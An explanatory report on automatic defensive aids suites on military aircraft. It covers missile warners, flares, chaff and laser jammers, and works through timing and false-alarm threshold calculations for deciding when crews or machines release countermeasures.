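# Automatic countermeasures on military aircraft: letting the defensive aids suite act by itself

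## The parts of a defensive aids suite

A defensive aids suite is the set of linked warners, dispensers and jammers that protects one aircraft against missiles. Many military transports, helicopters and fighters carry one. A sensor detects an approaching missile, a computer checks the detection, and the suite ejects decoys or aims a jamming laser at the missile. On many aircraft, all of this can happen before the pilot acts.

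Air forces have to decide which steps between a missile's launch and the aircraft's response a machine may take alone. The steps are noticing the launch, confirming that it is a missile, choosing a response and obtaining consent, the crew's approval of a particular release. Crews once did all of this themselves. The main reason to automate these steps is to save time. A shoulder-fired missile, which one soldier can launch, needs only 2 to 10 seconds to acquire and reach an aircraft, according to Laser Focus World's *IR countermeasures aim for safer flights*. The main objection is false alarms, because a suite that reacts to every flash of light wastes decoys and can start fires under the flight path.

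### How missiles find an aircraft, and what misleads them

A heat-seeking missile has an infrared sensor, called the seeker, in its nose and steers towards a strong source of heat, typically the engine exhaust. Bolkcom, Feickert and Elias (2005), in *Homeland Security*, a report for the US Congress on protecting airliners, point out that this guidance is passive. The missile transmits nothing, so the aircraft has no signal to intercept, and a warner has to detect the missile itself. Most shoulder-fired missiles work this way. They have a range of about four miles, so aircraft above 20,000 feet are fairly safe and the danger is greatest during take-off and landing.

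A radar-guided missile steers by radio pulses that bounce off its target. The pulses come from a radar on the ground, on another aircraft or in the missile itself. Because that radar has to transmit, an aircraft can carry a receiver that picks up the beam and alerts the crew. The alert shows that a radar is tracking the aircraft, but it may not show that anyone has fired.

Flares are the oldest and cheapest countermeasure against heat-seeking missiles. A flare burns white-hot, and its heat can draw the missile away from the engine if it crosses the seeker's field of view. Bolkcom and colleagues describe how flares and seekers have developed in response to each other since the 1960s. The first shoulder-fired missiles could lock on to a fast jet only from behind, and the sun could distract them. The next generation had cooled seekers, which let a gunner fire from the front or side, and included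 ways to counter flares. Third-generation seekers form a rough image of the target and can reject a flare that does not match it. Flares often fail against these newer missiles, although the US military has developed new types of flare in response.

Chaff does a similar job against radar. The dispenser throws out a cloud of fine reflective fibres, whose echo gives the radar a false target. The confusion gives the aircraft time to manoeuvre out of the radar beam, according to *M-130 General Purpose Dispenser*, an entry in an online catalogue of military equipment that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) ran.

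A directed infrared countermeasure uses a laser to mislead a heat-seeking missile's steering. Many of these missiles have a patterned disc spinning in front of the sensor, which chops the incoming heat into pulses. The missile's electronics calculate the target's direction from the timing of those pulses. A jammer shines infrared light at the seeker that flickers in its own pattern, so the electronics calculate a wrong direction and the missile steers away. Early jammers used lamps that spread their light widely, so little of it reached any one missile. A laser aimed from a turret delivers far more energy to the seeker.

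Bolkcom and colleagues wrote in 2005 that such lasers "may offer the most effective defense" against modern shoulder-fired missiles. Outsiders still cannot put a figure on their effectiveness because the Pentagon classifies its detailed test results.

The most important difference between these devices for delegation is what information each needs before it can work. Pilots can drop flares or switch on a lamp jammer as a precaution while descending into a dangerous airfield, with no missile in sight. They can't use a directed laser this way because its turret needs a target. The laser relies on a warner to find the missile, and it would mostly be useless if it had to wait for a pilot to find the missile and aim. None of these devices covers every threat. Flares and infrared lasers do nothing to a missile that a gunner steers by radio command or along a laser beam.

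### From sensor to release

The U.S. Army's UH-60M Black Hawk helicopter is the clearest public example of the whole chain. It can carry both the Common Missile Warning System (CMWS), a set of ultraviolet sensors with a processor, and the Common Infrared Countermeasures system (CIRCM), which adds two lasers in two pointing turrets. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) described the sequence in its annual report for fiscal 2018.

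When a soldier fires a heat-seeking missile at the helicopter, the sensors detect ultraviolet light from the burning rocket motor. As soon as the CMWS processor identifies a probable threat, it passes the tracking data to the CIRCM processor, which swings a turret towards the spot and starts jamming. Meanwhile, the CMWS processor keeps checking whether the detection is a real missile or a false alarm by comparing the light's behaviour with the natural and man-made clutter around it. If the software classes the detection as a real missile, a step called declaration, an audio alert sounds, a symbol appears on the cockpit display, and the dispenser releases flares as a second line of defence.

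So the laser fires before the processor has decided whether the threat is real. That order makes sense because a laser aimed at a false alarm uses up nothing the crew will need later, while flares are limited in number, visible for miles and hot enough to set fire to a field. The crew is alerted only after the jamming has begun. As DOT&E describes the system, a detection that the processor rejects would produce no alert, so a turret could point at a harmless light and return to rest without the pilots knowing.

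FAS's *Suite of Infrared Countermeasures [SIIRCM]*, a page from January 1999, describes a different arrangement in an earlier plan to use CMWS with another laser. The control unit chose between flares and the jammer. If it chose the jammer, the head turned to the threat's rough position, and a second processor compared data from the head's own infrared tracker with data from the warner before the head locked on and jammed. FAS gave a time of less than a second for the entire sequence, but this was for a development model against a simulated threat.

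On the U.S. Army's Chinook transport helicopter, the AN/ALE-47 dispenses the flares. The crew's operating manual, *TM 1-1520-240-10*, describes its parts. A central computer, the programmer, receives the warner's signal and works out the response. It then sends a fire command to one of two sequencers, each of which serves two dispensers. The sequencer finds a dispenser loaded with the right kind of cartridge, sends the electrical pulse that ejects it, and keeps count of the cartridges that remain and those that have misfired. Each magazine holds up to 30 cartridges, for a total of up to 120 on the aircraft.

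The programmer's choice comes from the mission data file, software that specialists write before the flight and that sets which types of countermeasure are released, how many and when. The specialists write the file days or months ahead, without knowing which missile will come, so delegating to the suite largely means delegating to them. BAE Systems' *ALE-47 Airborne Countermeasures Dispenser System* advertises the company's AN/ALE-47 as a product that "thinks for itself", but it would be more accurate to credit the thinking to the specialists.

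On the Chinook, a safety pin inserted in a switch on the fuselage stops firing current from reaching the sequencers, whatever the software commands. The crew also has a mode switch that sets how much of the sequence runs automatically.

A missile can hit an aircraft even when its defensive suite works as built. In December 2003 a shoulder-fired missile struck an engine of an American C-17 transport that had just left Baghdad, and in January 2004 another struck a C-5, a larger transport. Both aircraft carried defensive systems, and both landed. Bolkcom and colleagues report that a senior Air Force official saw no sign of a malfunction and guessed that sensor placement, altitude and manoeuvring had played a part.

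### From look-out to laser

The first flare systems depended on the crew seeing a missile launch. The U.S. Army's *TM 55-1510-222-10*, a manual for a fixed-wing aircraft, required both pilot and copilot to scan the terrain, and whichever of them recognised a launch pressed the flare button. The radar warning receiver showed only that a radar was tracking the aircraft and did not indicate a launch. Crews were to fire flares only if they had seen a launch or a radar-guided weapon had locked on to them. Under the U.S. Army's *TM 1-1510-224-10*, the pilot who saw the launch fired, took command of the dispenser and told the other pilot what had happened.

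Chinook crews had more people to keep watch. The U.S. Army's *TM 55-1520-240-23-10* lists six firing switches, four in the cabin and one on each pilot's control stick. One press fired one flare, and holding the switch down fired another every 2.5 seconds. Crews fired the flares by hand, but the system replaced failed ones automatically. A sensor checked for the heat of ignition, and if a flare failed to light, the electronics fired a second and, if necessary, a third before waiting for another press.

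When crews had to spot missiles themselves, they released no flares against the ones they missed. Engineers first tried to solve this problem with radar. The AN/ALQ-156, which the Army flew on Chinooks and several smaller aircraft, sent out pulses around the aircraft and detected echoes whose frequency had shifted, as happens when an object approaches. It then signalled the M-130 flare dispenser. FAS's *Transitioned Electronic Countermeasures Avionics and Training Device* describes this link as automatic, though the crew could still work the dispenser by hand. Public sources are vague about when the system entered service, but by January 1999 FAS counted it among the old equipment awaiting replacement.

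Optical warners did the same job without transmitting anything. The AN/AAR-47 has four sensors that detect radiation from a rocket motor, and it warns the pilots and commands the release of flares. DOT&E dates its full-rate production to 1987 and counted 2,900 systems delivered worldwide by 2011, for aircraft including Navy and Marine Corps helicopters, C-130 variants and the MV-22 tiltrotor. By then, sensors had routinely triggered flares on American military aircraft for more than two decades.

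The AN/ALE-47 introduced the programmable dispenser. The Air Force led this joint programme, and the Navy planned to buy 520 systems between fiscal 1998 and 2003 to replace the older AN/ALE-39. In its entry on the system, FAS expected crews to have trouble adjusting, because years with the unreliable older dispenser had shaped their habits and they would have to learn to trust one that released what they had selected. In *ALE-47 airborne countermeasures dispenser system*, BAE Systems now claims more than 4,000 installations in over 30 countries.

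The laser jammer took longer than planned. In January 1995 the Pentagon merged an Army laser-jammer project with a Navy and Air Force missile-warner project, intending to field both across the services. The jammer, the Advanced Threat Infrared Countermeasures system (ATIRCM), ran so late that the Army split the two and deployed the warner, the Common Missile Warning System (CMWS), without it. DOT&E recorded about 68 aircraft with CMWS in fiscal 2005. The Army then restricted its use in the combat theatre over performance concerns, and lifted the restriction after correcting training problems. DOT&E's *Advanced Threat Infrared Countermeasures / Common Missile Warning System (ATIRCM/CMWS)* dates full-rate production to May 2006. Without the jammer, the system could only cue flares.

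The Air Force put a laser into regular service sooner, on larger aircraft that had room for it. Its Large Aircraft Infrared Countermeasures system (LAIRCM, or AN/AAQ-24) combines an ultraviolet warning sensor, a processor and a laser turret. The service authorised full-rate production of 163 systems in May 2005, and DOT&E's *Large Aircraft Infrared Countermeasures (LAIRCM)* lists the C-17, the C-130 and the MH-53 helicopter as the first aircraft to carry the system. A second phase added an infrared warning sensor and a smaller turret. The laser needs no action from the crew, and DOT&E describes the system's purpose as "automatic protection".

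Missile attacks on helicopters in Iraq and Afghanistan revived ATIRCM. The Army declared it an urgent need in 2008 and equipped the first unit in November 2009. Because of its weight, it was used only on the Chinook, where it stayed far longer than planned and its engineers came to think well of it. In May 2026 DVIDS, the US military's news service, announced that the Army had retired it after 16 years.

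Its successor is the lighter CIRCM, which the Pentagon authorised in April 2009. The Army did not finish operational testing on the Black Hawk until November 2019, ahead of a decision planned for March 2021 on producing up to 596 units. DOT&E judged the system effective against shoulder-fired missiles but found that pilots had difficulty reaching the control switches. This makes it harder for a crew to overrule the system in the seconds available. The Army set about moving the control panel.

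Other countries use similar arrangements. The Eurofighter Typhoon, which Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain developed together, carries a suite called Praetorian that links radar and missile warners to jammers, towed decoys and dispensers for chaff and flares, and can respond automatically. Russia's Su-57 fighter has laser turrets, the 101KS-O. In *机载定向红外对抗系统* ("Airborne directed infrared countermeasure systems"), a June article in the Chinese army's newspaper, Wu and Zhang (2026) describe the Su-57 as one of the few fighters with such a system built in. They explain that these systems are rare on fighters because the equipment is heavy and bulky enough to reduce range and agility.

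Wu and Zhang use the American AN/AAQ-24 as their example and describe its sequence, from ultraviolet warning to jamming, as fully automatic. They do not discuss what Chinese aircraft carry, so the article is evidence only of how the Chinese army's newspaper explains the technique. They add that one turret usually jams one missile at a time, the most threatening, so the number of turrets limits how many missiles a suite can jam at once. American summaries tend to leave this limit out. Because of it, Wu and Zhang recommend combining the laser with flares, manoeuvre and careful choice of route.

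## Working out how much time there is

A crew can approve a release only if the missile leaves them time to do it. To find out, take the missile's flight time, subtract the time the warner needs to reach a declaration, and subtract the time a decoy must already have been burning when the missile arrives. What remains is the time a person has to notice the alert, decide and press a switch:

time left for a person = (launch distance ÷ average missile speed) − time to declaration − decoy lead time

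Suppose the missile averages 500 metres per second, the warner declares it 1.0 second after launch, and a decoy must be burning 1.5 seconds before impact. These are round figures to show the method. Real values vary between missiles, and militaries classify most of them.

A missile launched from 3 km away flies for 6 seconds. The warner and the decoy need 2.5 seconds between them, which leaves a person 3.5 seconds to act. From 2 km the flight lasts 4 seconds and leaves 1.5. From 1 km it lasts only 2 seconds, so even a suite that releases flares the instant it declares a missile would be half a second late.

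The machine takes 2.5 seconds at every distance, so the time left for a person to decide shrinks proportionally much faster than the flight time. Moving the launch from 3 km to 2 km shortens the flight by a third but cuts the decision time by more than half.

### Replacing the round figures

A real attack gives a check on the speed. In April 1994 a missile brought down the Rwandan president's jet as it approached Kigali. Graner and Panebianco (2025), in *Inference uncertainty about an aircraft crash*, reconstructed the shot as an exercise for physics students. They estimated the missile's path at 1.56 km, give or take 0.36 km, and used published thrust and speed figures for three common types of shoulder-fired missile to calculate a flight of 3.2 to 3.8 seconds. The average speed was therefore roughly 410 to 490 metres per second, so 500 is a little fast for that shot.

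The average also depends on the distance. In their model the missile accelerates steadily until its motor burns out, after 2 to 3.5 seconds, and then coasts at top speed. A missile with only 1 km to fly spends most or all of the trip still gathering speed. Applying the model to the three launch distances, with the same 2.5 seconds for the machine, gives these results:

| Launch distance | Flight at 500 m/s | Time left for a person | Flight in Graner and Panebianco's model | Time left for a person |
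|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 km | 6.0 s | 3.5 s | 4.8 to 5.7 s | 2.3 to 3.2 s |
| 2 km | 4.0 s | 1.5 s | 3.6 to 4.4 s | 1.1 to 1.9 s |
| 1 km | 2.0 s | none (0.5 s short) | 2.5 to 3.0 s | 0 to 0.5 s |

The short launch leaves slightly more time than the round figures suggest, and the long one leaves less. The model probably exaggerates the reduction for the long launch, because a real missile loses speed to drag once its motor stops. Both sets of flight times are compatible with *Optimisation of Flare and Chaff Programs* (Hovland, 2006), a Norwegian defence research report that gives 3 to 10 seconds as the typical length of a missile attack.

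The aircraft's own movement matters about as much as the type of missile. The jet at Kigali was flying at about 77 metres per second. A missile 2 km away and travelling at 500 metres per second would reach such an aircraft in 4.7 seconds from behind or 3.5 seconds head-on. Of that time, the person has 2.2 seconds in the chase and 1.0 second in the head-on case.

There is less public evidence about how long declaration takes. FAS timed a development model at under a second against a simulated threat, so one second for declaration alone is a reasonable guess. A warner that collects more evidence before it declares will take longer, leaving the crew less time.

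The 1.5 seconds for the decoy is the least certain of the three figures. In *Pre-emptive Infrared Countermeasures*, a doctoral thesis funded by a flare manufacturer, Jackman (2011) explains that a flare should reach its peak brightness in less than a second and burn for about four. The missile then needs some time to steer far enough off course to miss. Jackman simulated attacks on a fast jet and a C-130 transport, releasing flares at different moments during the missile's flight. Flares worked against most of the threats when the aircraft released them around the time of missile launch. A suite that waits for a declaration cannot react that early, so the 1.5-second mark is better understood as the last chance to release a flare than as a good time to do so. A crew that takes all of its 3.5 seconds to decide may get a less effective flare.

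For a laser, the time to subtract is the time it takes to neutralise a missile after detecting it. *Turning Down The Heat*, an article in the trade magazine Asian Military Review, puts this at 2 to 5 seconds for a typical directed infrared countermeasure. Against a missile that flies for 4 seconds and is detected instantly, the laser would finish between 2 seconds before impact and 1 second too late. This helps explain why the Black Hawk's laser starts jamming before the warner has made its declaration.

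### How quickly people respond

Published reaction times range from under a second to most of a minute, mainly because the experiments asked pilots to do very different things.

The fastest relevant response times come from a computer model of how pilots perceive cockpit warnings, which gave 0.82 seconds for warnings with a voice prompt and 1.37 seconds for warnings without one. Its developers compared the model with flight-simulator tests in which four types of warning, using voice prompts and flashing messages, appeared at random. Graner and Panebianco allow a pilot only about 0.1 second to react, but they offer this as an order of magnitude, and it is too short for someone who has to understand an alert first.

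Better alerts can save some time. In the experiments in *Effects of Acoustic Design Parameters of Aural Alerts on Reaction Time*, people reacted faster to shorter, more tightly spaced sounds, and faster to an urgent voice than to a monotone one. Further compression of the sounds brought smaller gains, so this method can save only a limited amount of time.

Psychologists reported in 1991 that an unexpected visual event slowed people's reactions by up to 0.7 seconds compared with a control group. A missile attack may surprise a crew because, as Hovland notes, a mission typically lasts several hours and an attack a few seconds. If a crew member needs 0.8 to 1.4 seconds to respond to a warning and surprise adds another 0.7, the total is 1.5 to 2.1 seconds. Adding figures from separate experiments is crude, but the result is as long as the whole allowance for a launch from 2 km.

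A strong startle may do more harm. The Flight Safety Foundation reported on a study by Gillen, who cited earlier work suggesting that startled people can think less clearly for up to 30 seconds. That claim is second-hand, and impaired thinking would not necessarily stop someone from pressing a button. But 30 seconds is three times as long as the longest attack in Hovland's range.

At the slow end, 16 pilots flew an Airbus A320 simulator in which the airspeed readings became unreliable. Test pilots took 23.4 seconds on average to react, and airline pilots took 42.6. Werfelman (2023), in *Managing the Unexpected*, calls the study small, so the gap between the groups may not hold for pilots in general. It matters more here that both groups took a long time. Unreliable airspeed forces a pilot to work out what has gone wrong before acting.

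A trained crew member can probably give consent in one or two seconds if that only means pressing a button whenever the alert sounds, but then the press adds almost no judgement to what the software has already decided. If the crew member must check whether the missile is real, the task starts to resemble the airspeed problem, and none of the flights in the table lasts long enough for that.

Pilots do not always make even a simple, well-drilled response promptly. Fabre, Jahanpour and Causse (2020), in *Human Mirror Neuron System Based Alarms in the Cockpit*, studied the "Pull Up" alarm, which tells pilots that they are about to hit the ground and must climb at once. They write that pilots do not always react well to it, and suggest that stress and the alarm's weak visual signal are part of the reason.

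None of these experiments put a crew under missile fire. A helicopter crew over hostile ground expects trouble and has rehearsed its response, which should bring its reaction time closer to the one-second end of the range. Fear and a heavy workload would lengthen it.

### Firing flares by hand

The U.S. Army's Chinook manual includes a drill for spotting missiles and firing flares without automatic equipment, which makes a good baseline. Crews use it when the helicopter's radar missile detector, which needs ten minutes to warm up, is not working. Whichever crew member sees the launch is responsible for firing three flares or holding the button down, which releases one every 2.5 seconds. The drill calls for an intercom announcement of the launch and the flares only after that. If the crew sees more than one missile, it keeps firing at 3-second intervals until the helicopter is clear.

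Under the drill, whoever has the information decides without asking the aircraft commander for permission, presumably because a conversation would use up the available time. The only automatic step is replacing a flare that fails to light, which happens within 75 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the fastest human response time above.

If a crew member is looking at the right patch of ground and presses the button one second after launch, the flares leave at 1.0, 3.5 and 6.0 seconds. On the round figures, a flare has to be burning by 4.5 seconds against a missile fired from 3 km, so two of the three are in time. From 2 km the deadline is 2.5 seconds and only one flare is in time. From 1 km the deadline is 0.5 seconds and none is.

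On these assumptions, an alert lookout is as fast as the automatic suite, since both release at one second. But a lookout may see the missile two seconds late or not at all, so the warner's advantage comes as much from continuous monitoring as from speed.

### Where consent fits

When a crew member must consent to the release after the warner's alert, the total delay is one second for the machine plus one or two for the person. From 3 km, this leaves roughly one or two seconds to spare, using round figures. From 2 km it is marginal, because a crew member who responds in 0.8 seconds is in time but one who takes 2 seconds is not. From 1 km even an automatic release is at best barely in time, and from any closer it is too late.

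On the round figures, automation therefore makes the most difference when a missile takes between 2.5 and 4.5 seconds to arrive, because an automatic release is in time and a human one may not be. A faster missile is too fast for the automatic suite, and a slower one leaves the crew time to consent even if the person needs 2 seconds. Shoulder-fired missiles often arrive within this 2.5 to 4.5 second interval, since Hovland's times for a typical attack start at 3 seconds.

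Against missiles with the shortest flight times, only decoys released before the launch help. Releasing them early lets the crew decide in a calmer moment, but it uses up flares whether or not anyone fires. Hovland counts 15 to 30 cartridges in a typical dispenser and 2 to 10 dispensers on an aircraft, and says that because of this limited supply, crews mostly release decoys only after detecting a threat.

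The crew also has to choose a setting before it knows how far away a launch will be. An optical warner does not measure distance directly, but its software can estimate the time to impact from how quickly the light brightens. A rule such as "ask the pilot only when there is time" would depend on that estimate being right. Without such a rule, a single setting has to cover every distance, so a crew that wants protection against launches from 2 km also has to accept automatic releases against launches from 4 km.

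The crew could also use the seconds it takes to approve countermeasures for other tasks. In the U.S. Army's *Aircraft survivability equipment saving lives in war*, Pat Shores, a senior Army aviator, says the automatic warner reduces the crew's "immediate reaction workload" and lets them respond faster to the attacker on the ground. The Army was promoting its own equipment, but the point about workload is plausible because the person who would approve the flares may also be flying the aircraft.

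### Radar-guided missiles from far away

The crew has more time when the missile comes from much farther away. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) describes a simulator for training software in long-range air combat. In one test, an air-to-air missile flew at an F-16 that was 30 km away and holding a straight course. It took 36 seconds to hit with a simple steering method and 28 seconds with a more elaborate one. The missile was about twice as fast as the shoulder-fired types, but it had ten times as far to go as a missile from 3 km. After the same 2.5 seconds for the machine, the crew would have 25 to 33 seconds. Sun and Tan call the test a qualitative check and do not claim that it matches a real weapon, but an error of several seconds would still leave a person time to think.

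The harder problem is knowing when a missile was launched. A radar warning receiver reports tracking, not launches, so a crew may know for minutes that someone could fire without knowing whether anyone has. If the first clear sign of a missile comes only when it is close, the crew has just the remaining flight time to respond, which may be as short as for a heat-seeking missile.

The U.S. Army instructs the pilot or copilot to fire chaff and begin an evasive manoeuvre when the radar warning sounds. Training doctrine sets the number and spacing of the chaff bursts, and the crew enters them before take-off, so releasing the chaff takes one press. Automating that press would save about a second out of perhaps thirty, and a pilot would still have to fly the manoeuvre.

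## Setting how sure the warner must be

The timing calculations above assumed that the warner declares a missile one second after launch. It could declare sooner on weaker evidence, or later on stronger evidence. Engineers control this with a threshold, the amount of evidence the software requires before it treats a detection as a missile. A low threshold catches faint and distant missiles but also lets through more clutter, which causes more false alarms. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the warner then misses some missiles and recognises others too late.

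### What the sensors measure

A burning rocket motor emits ultraviolet light. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs the sun's shortest ultraviolet wavelengths, so to a sensor that detects only those wavelengths, the motor stands out against an almost black background. A few other light sources also show up, including friendly flares and rockets. According to *Two-color infrared missile warning sensors* (2005), these sensors detect older missiles at 3 to 5 km, about the maximum range of a shoulder-fired missile. Newer propellants burn less brightly, so the sensor detects the missile later and the aircraft has less time. Al Roberts, who works on missile warners for the U.S. Army, told DVIDS that the ultraviolet sensors were "maxed out".

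Infrared sensors detect the same motor from much farther away, but they also pick up hot buildings, chimneys and sunlight glinting off water. High false alarm rates held infrared warners back for years. Engineers reduced the problem by comparing two infrared wavelengths, or "colours". Hot carbon dioxide in a missile's exhaust emits strongly in one, while the exhaust is relatively faint in the other, a nearby band below 4 micrometres. A missile is therefore much brighter in one band, whereas a glint or a warm roof shows up in both. *Correlated two-color midinfrared background characteristics* (2000) describes flights that measured how ordinary backgrounds look in such a pair of bands.

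EADS, a European manufacturer, worked on a two-colour sensor from the mid-1990s. In FlightGlobal's *Manufacturer aims prototype of two-colour sensor at Airbus A400M transport*, the company criticises ultraviolet sensors for blind spots towards the sun and single-colour infrared sensors for false alarms over towns, but it was selling the replacement for both.

A pulse-Doppler radar warner measures the missile's distance by timing radar echoes, and its closing speed from the shift in their frequency. It can therefore calculate the time to impact, which an optical sensor can only estimate, and it still works after the missile's motor burns out. But its transmissions can reveal the aircraft, a shoulder-fired missile returns only a weak echo, and the direction the warner gives is too coarse to aim a laser.

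Some designs combine the two methods. The trade journalist Haystead described a BAE Systems design in which an optical warner finds a possible threat and a small radar tracker then measures its distance. If the object is not coming towards the aircraft, the suite can ignore it.

### Separating a missile from clutter

*Signal Processing Improvements for Missile Warning Sensors*, a 1997 paper by Peli, Monsen and colleagues from an American company and an Air Force laboratory, describes how the software does this with infrared images. The software estimates the background from the band where missiles are faint, then subtracts that estimate from the band where they are bright. It measures how much the remaining image fluctuates and keeps only the points brighter than some multiple of that fluctuation. This multiple is the threshold. The software then joins points from successive images into tracks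 and checks whether a track behaves like a missile.

In heavy clutter, their two-colour filter either cut false detections a hundredfold at the same range or extended the detection range by 45 per cent at the same false detection rate. A second technique added ten successive images together, over 0.4 seconds, before applying the threshold. To test it, they inserted a faint missile into real infrared images of a city and counted the false detections as they varied the threshold. The counts are per image, for every 10,000 pixels:

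| Chance of detecting the missile | False detections, missile at 3 to 4 km | False detections, missile at 5 to 6 km |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.12 | 8.8 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 14 |
| 70% | 0.29 | 19.7 |
| 80% | 0.48 | 94.5 |
| 87% | 1.55 | 220 |

At the shorter range, raising the chance of detection from 80 to 87 per cent adds 1.07 false detections, more than twice the number produced at 80 per cent. Matching these chances of detection at the longer range produces roughly 70 to 200 times as many false detections. These are raw detections, and the tracking stage removes most of them before they can cause an alarm.

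Taking longer would make the warner surer, since each extra image gives the software more evidence, but it would leave less time for the crew to react or the decoy to work. The Air Force programme behind this work aimed to declare more than 90 per cent of threats within two seconds of a missile first crossing the detection threshold, with less than one false alarm per hour (McCamey, Marko and colleagues, 1996, *Detection in clutter enhancement*). On the round figures used earlier, a warner that takes the full two seconds against a missile from 2 km leaves half a second before the decoy must be burning.

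### When a response is worth its cost

Suppose the evidence so far gives a probability p that a detection is a real missile. The suite can respond or hold back, and either choice may be wrong. Let C be the cost of responding when there is no missile, and L the loss if a real missile goes unanswered. Treat the correct choices as free. Then:

expected cost of responding = (1 − p) × C

expected cost of holding back = p × L

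Responding is cheaper when (1 − p) × C is less than p × L. Adding p × C to both sides gives C < p × (C + L), so the suite should respond when:

p > C ÷ (C + L)

If losing the aircraft is 10,000 times as bad as a needless release, the threshold is 1 in 10,001, or about 0.01 per cent, so the suite should release flares even when the detection is almost certainly false. If L equals C, the threshold is one half, and the suite should respond only when a missile is more likely than not. The ratio is nearer to 10,000 when a helicopter and its crew are weighed against a handful of flares. It would be near one for a response that could itself destroy something as valuable as the aircraft.

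L has to be the loss that the response would prevent, which is less than the value of the aircraft because some missiles miss anyway, some aircraft survive a hit, and flares do not always work. If flares save the aircraft from only half of the missiles that would otherwise destroy it, L halves and the threshold doubles to about 1 in 5,000.

The harm from releasing flares needlessly changes during a flight. Over dry farmland, they may start a fire. Using the first few flares from a full magazine does little harm, but using the last few leaves the aircraft without decoys for the next missile. A threshold that suits the start of a mission may therefore be too low by the end of it.

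### How rare missiles are

The rule depends on p, which depends on how often anyone fires at the aircraft, and the sensor cannot measure that frequency. Militaries keep the real figures secret. DOT&E, for example, disclosed that one warner's false alarm rate for gunfire was below the requirement, but the requirement is classified. The figures below are therefore assumptions.

If the warner raises one false alarm every 10 flight hours and the aircraft meets one real missile every 20,000 hours, the crew gets 2,000 false alarms for every real missile. Even if the warner detects every missile, only 1 alarm in 2,001, or about 0.05 per cent, is real.

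Only 0.05 per cent of this warner's alarms are real, but that is five times the threshold for L = 10,000C. On these figures the suite should release flares at every alarm, although 2,000 of every 2,001 releases would be needless. Responding to every alarm breaks even at L = 2,000C and is far from justified if L equals C.

Crews would routinely get false alarms. The chance of at least one in a 3-hour flight is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26 per cent, if false alarms arrive independently and at a steady rate. In practice they probably cluster over cities and industrial areas. A pilot who flew 100 such missions would expect about 30 false alarms and have a 1.5 per cent chance of meeting a missile. The Army had to deal with false alarms from CMWS in Iraq.

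An alarm from the same warner would be far more likely to be real in heavy fighting. If the aircraft met a missile every 200 hours, there would be 20 false alarms for each real one, so about 5 per cent of alarms would be real. On a training flight at home that share is close to zero, so an alarm justifies almost no response. With one missile per 20,000 hours, the 1996 programme's limit of one false alarm per hour would allow up to 20,000 false alarms per missile. At that rate, flares would cost more than they saved even if L = 10,000C.

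These calculations treat all alarms as equally convincing, but some are weaker than others. The rule applies to the weakest detection that the threshold lets through. Suppose the assumed warner detects 80 per cent of missiles, and lowering its threshold would raise this to 87 per cent while multiplying the false alarms by 3.2, the same proportion as the false detections at 3 to 4 km in the table. Over 20,000 hours, the change would add about 4,500 false alarms and catch an extra 0.07 of a missile, or roughly 64,000 extra false alarms for each extra missile caught. At L = 10,000C this is too many for flares, but it would be acceptable for a response that costs a tenth as much.

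### Two thresholds in one system

The rule explains why the Black Hawk's CIRCM starts its laser when a threat is probable but holds the flares and the crew's alert until the threat is declared. The laser has a lower threshold because a needless laser response does less harm than a needless salvo of flares.

This arrangement also makes waiting less risky. A suite with only flares must release them either early on weak evidence or late on strong evidence. With the laser already jamming, CMWS can spend longer on its checks without leaving the aircraft undefended.

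Any effective laser also raises the threshold for releasing flares. If the laser defeats nine missiles in ten by itself, which is another assumption, flares can prevent only a tenth of the original loss. L then drops from 10,000C to 1,000C, and the flare threshold rises from about 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. The assumed warner's average alarm, at 0.05 per cent, would no longer justify a release.

A needless laser response can still do harm, because CIRCM has only two turrets and two false cues at once could delay its response to a real missile. The Army therefore set separate requirements in its 2017 request for proposals for a CMWS replacement, the Limited Interim Missile Warning System (LIMWS). Haystead reported that bidders had to meet a "false alarm rate" for detections that release flares and a "false cue rate" for those that start the laser.

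Other suites use a single decision to alert the crew and start the countermeasure. According to DOT&E, the Distributed Aperture Infrared Countermeasures system (DAIRCM) on the Navy's MH-60S and AH-1Z helicopters does both on the same detection. This is simpler, and the crew always knows when the laser is firing. But a threshold low enough to start the laser early also gives the crew more false alerts.

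### What the CIRCM tests found

In 2018 the Army fired real missiles at CIRCM at a proving ground in Utah, without mounting it on an aircraft. That year it also flew the system through ultraviolet and infrared clutter in Alabama, New Mexico and Houston. DOT&E reported that the turrets turned to the positions the warner gave them and that the lasers jammed effectively. The system ran for an average of 115 hours between serious failures, which gives it about a 91 per cent chance of completing an 11-hour mission. The requirement was 214 hours, which would give a 95 per cent chance.

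The operational test on the Black Hawk ran from February to November 2019. The Army flew over forest, coast, mountains, snow and cities to expose the warner to different backgrounds. DOT&E judged the system favourably against both vehicle-launched and shoulder-fired heat-seeking missiles, and found its reliability acceptable.

It also found a fault that no choice of threshold can fix. Electromagnetic interference from other equipment on the helicopter made CIRCM's tracker jitter, which could reduce the laser power reaching the missile and make the system restart. The Army adopted workarounds while it developed a solution. A restart during an attack would be a particular problem for a two-threshold design, because the laser would stop while CMWS was still gathering evidence, and the flares would launch no earlier unless the software accounted for the loss of the laser. DOT&E's other complaint,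 that the control panel was hard to reach, does not affect how soon jamming begins, because the laser starts without the crew.

DOT&E put the detailed results in a classified report, so outsiders cannot tell how often CIRCM jammed something harmless. Measuring this also takes a lot of flying. Shephard Media's *CIRCM tests carried out on UH-60M* describes eight missions, by day and night, that produced just over 40 hours of data. A warner that averaged one false alarm per 10 hours would raise about four in that time. If the testers saw none, they could be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate was below about one per 13 hours. Showing with the same confidence that it was below one per 100 hours would take about 300 hours without a false alarm.

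### Learned classifiers

Engineers can write the rules that separate missiles from clutter or train a classifier to derive them from labelled examples of both. As early as 1996, McCamey and colleagues' warner programme included a neural algorithm that compared sensor data with models of clutter. Cheryl Paradis of BAE Systems told Haystead in 2017 that missiles' characteristics could now change too quickly for the old approach of studying each type in advance. She presented machine learning as a way to recognise a missile that nobody had seen before.

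BAE Systems (2024) announced that it had delivered 400 two-colour warners to the Army under the LIMWS programme, with machine learning algorithms that detect threats and cue both lasers and flares. The company described the system as proven in combat but gave no false alarm rate. DOT&E's *Limited Interim Missile Warning System (LIMWS)*, published after testing ended in 2022, rates the system effective enough to support operations. The Army had cut back the planned tests to save time. The testers collected data on false alarms, but DOT&E put the details of the system's effectiveness in a classified report.

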